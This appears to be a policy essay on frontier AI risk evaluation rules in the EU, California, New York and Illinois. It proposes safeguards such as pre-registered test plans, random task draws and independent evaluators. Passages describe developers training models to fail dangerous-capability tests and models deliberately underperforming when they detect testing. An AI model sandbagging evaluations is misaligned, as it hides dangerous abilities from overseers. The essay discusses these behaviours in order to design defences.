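European and American rules now cover parts of this protocol, but none of the requirements in the table makes a developer deposit its test plan before testing.

| Rules | Methods and thresholds | Internal use | Outside review | Status in December 2026 |
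|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Methods at least state of the art; the developer decides what risk is acceptable | The developer reports how it uses the model, including to develop other models | Independent evaluators generally test the model | Voluntary, applies to signatories |
| California, SB 53 | The developer describes its own | Covered by the developer's framework; summaries normally every three months | The developer describes how it uses third parties | In force since January 2026 |
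| New York, RAISE Act | The developer describes its own, and gives reasons for important changes | As in California | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer describes its own | As in California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

According to Delaney and colleagues, the laws in California and New York set no minimum standard for a developer's plan to manage its risks. They find the European rules less clear about internal use, although the code defines "use" to include the developer's own use.

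New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, publish summaries of its assessments by the time it releases a model, and avoid misleading statements about the risks. But the developer has 30 days after making an important change to its framework to publish the change and a justification. A developer that changed a rule eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did in May 2025, could therefore wait until 22 days after the launch to publish the change.

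The same law could make a voluntary lock enforceable. If a large developer wrote the eight steps into its framework, skipping one would break the law, and New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate.

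New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers will send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has set up a research centre that will evaluate AI systems independently and help officials review developers' frameworks. The centre might eventually provide the outside recalculation in the seventh step.

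Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The law also includes checks on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and rules on publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the auditor examines compliance with the law's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer writes the framework, so it could set a weak threshold and pass the audit by applying that threshold faithfully.

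Federal law could change these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive but had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

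### New risks and familiar tests

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because tests chosen that way could miss new risks. As in registered research, the developer can label findings from outside the plan as exploratory. The conventions could let such findings raise the risk estimate immediately but lower it only after a new, registered test confirms them. They could also give each assessment an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

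Locking the plan doesn't help if an exploratory finding shows that the main test measured the wrong thing. The developer should then discard a reassuring result, even if the test followed the plan perfectly. A rule requiring the developer to report the planned result as its conclusion would do harm.

A developer that knows the tasks in a fixed test can also train its model on them. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the developer could train the model to fail those tasks while leaving the ability largely intact. An outside body could instead hold a bank of 2,000 tasks and draw 200 after the developer has frozen the model. If the developer had obtained 100 tasks from the bank, the test would contain about ten of them. The body could publish a hash of the bank beforehand and make the draw depend on the next national lottery numbers, to show that nobody picked the tasks to suit a result.

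Even with a secret draw, a model could recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Ordinary work, as in the speed-up trial, gives the model fewer clues than an artificial exam, but no ordinary work can safely test whether it would help build a biological weapon. Evaluators inside the company could compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its everyday use. If the two differed, the results of the planned tests would deserve less weight.

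### Access, money and time

Limited access weakens outside checks. The investigators at OpenAI were allowed into the building but still could not get some of the data they needed. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators any information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer would have to share with them. Developers worry that visitors will see trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors and limiting what they can take away. But restricting access for this reason reduces how much a developer's outside team can recalculate.

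Evaluators who depend on developers for income have a reason to be lenient. Some follow written rules meant to protect their independence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and has published some reports separately from the developers. Such rules help, but an evaluator may still fear losing its next contract. A better funding model is in New York's law, which charges large developers a share of the cost of running the office that enforces it. The companies provide the money but do not choose who receives it. A similar levy could pay for the parameter panel and the recalculations.

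A levy would not create more evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Evaluators may also want to stay on good terms with developers to secure future access, even if someone else pays them.

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a plan. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw should be able to withdraw the model at once, without asking a registry or a panel. Urgent releases are harder to handle, such as when a new version fixes a serious security weakness in the old one and every day of testing leaves users exposed. The conventions could allow a temporary release if an outside body agrees within two days and the developer completes the planned tests within a month. Developers would have a reason to call ordinary launches urgent, so the registry should publish how often each developer uses this route.

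A plan can also save time when there is little of it. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases left only hours or days to consider test results. A team that has already agreed what each result would mean has less to argue about in that time.

### Making an estimate easier to raise than to lower

Developers benefit from low risk estimates, so a regulator could let them raise an estimate freely but require outside approval to lower it. Urgent warnings would then need no permission, and the outside body could concentrate on the changes that developers have a motive to make. Britain already treats changes to pressure-vessel inspection dates in a similar way.

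The rule itself biases estimates upward. Suppose staff find ten honest errors in an estimate in one year. Five of the corrections would each raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5, and the other five would each lower it by the same factor, so together they should cancel out. If the developer makes all five upward corrections and the outside body approves only three of the five downward ones, the estimate ends up 2.25 times too high. Over several years, this could make the estimates useless for deciding which danger to deal with first, and developers would spend money on safeguards they did not need.

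The rule is meant to encourage warnings, but it might also make an employee with early evidence of a new danger hesitate to raise an estimate if the company will struggle to lower it again. A developer that expects this difficulty has a reason to make its first estimate as low as it can, so the outside panel should set the starting values.

A few changes would reduce these problems. An early increase could lapse after 60 days unless further tests supported it. The outside body could be required to rule on a proposed reduction within two weeks and publish its reasons. It could also check a random sample of inputs for errors in both directions, because AI developers, like Dutch chemical companies, have little reason to report errors in their own favour.
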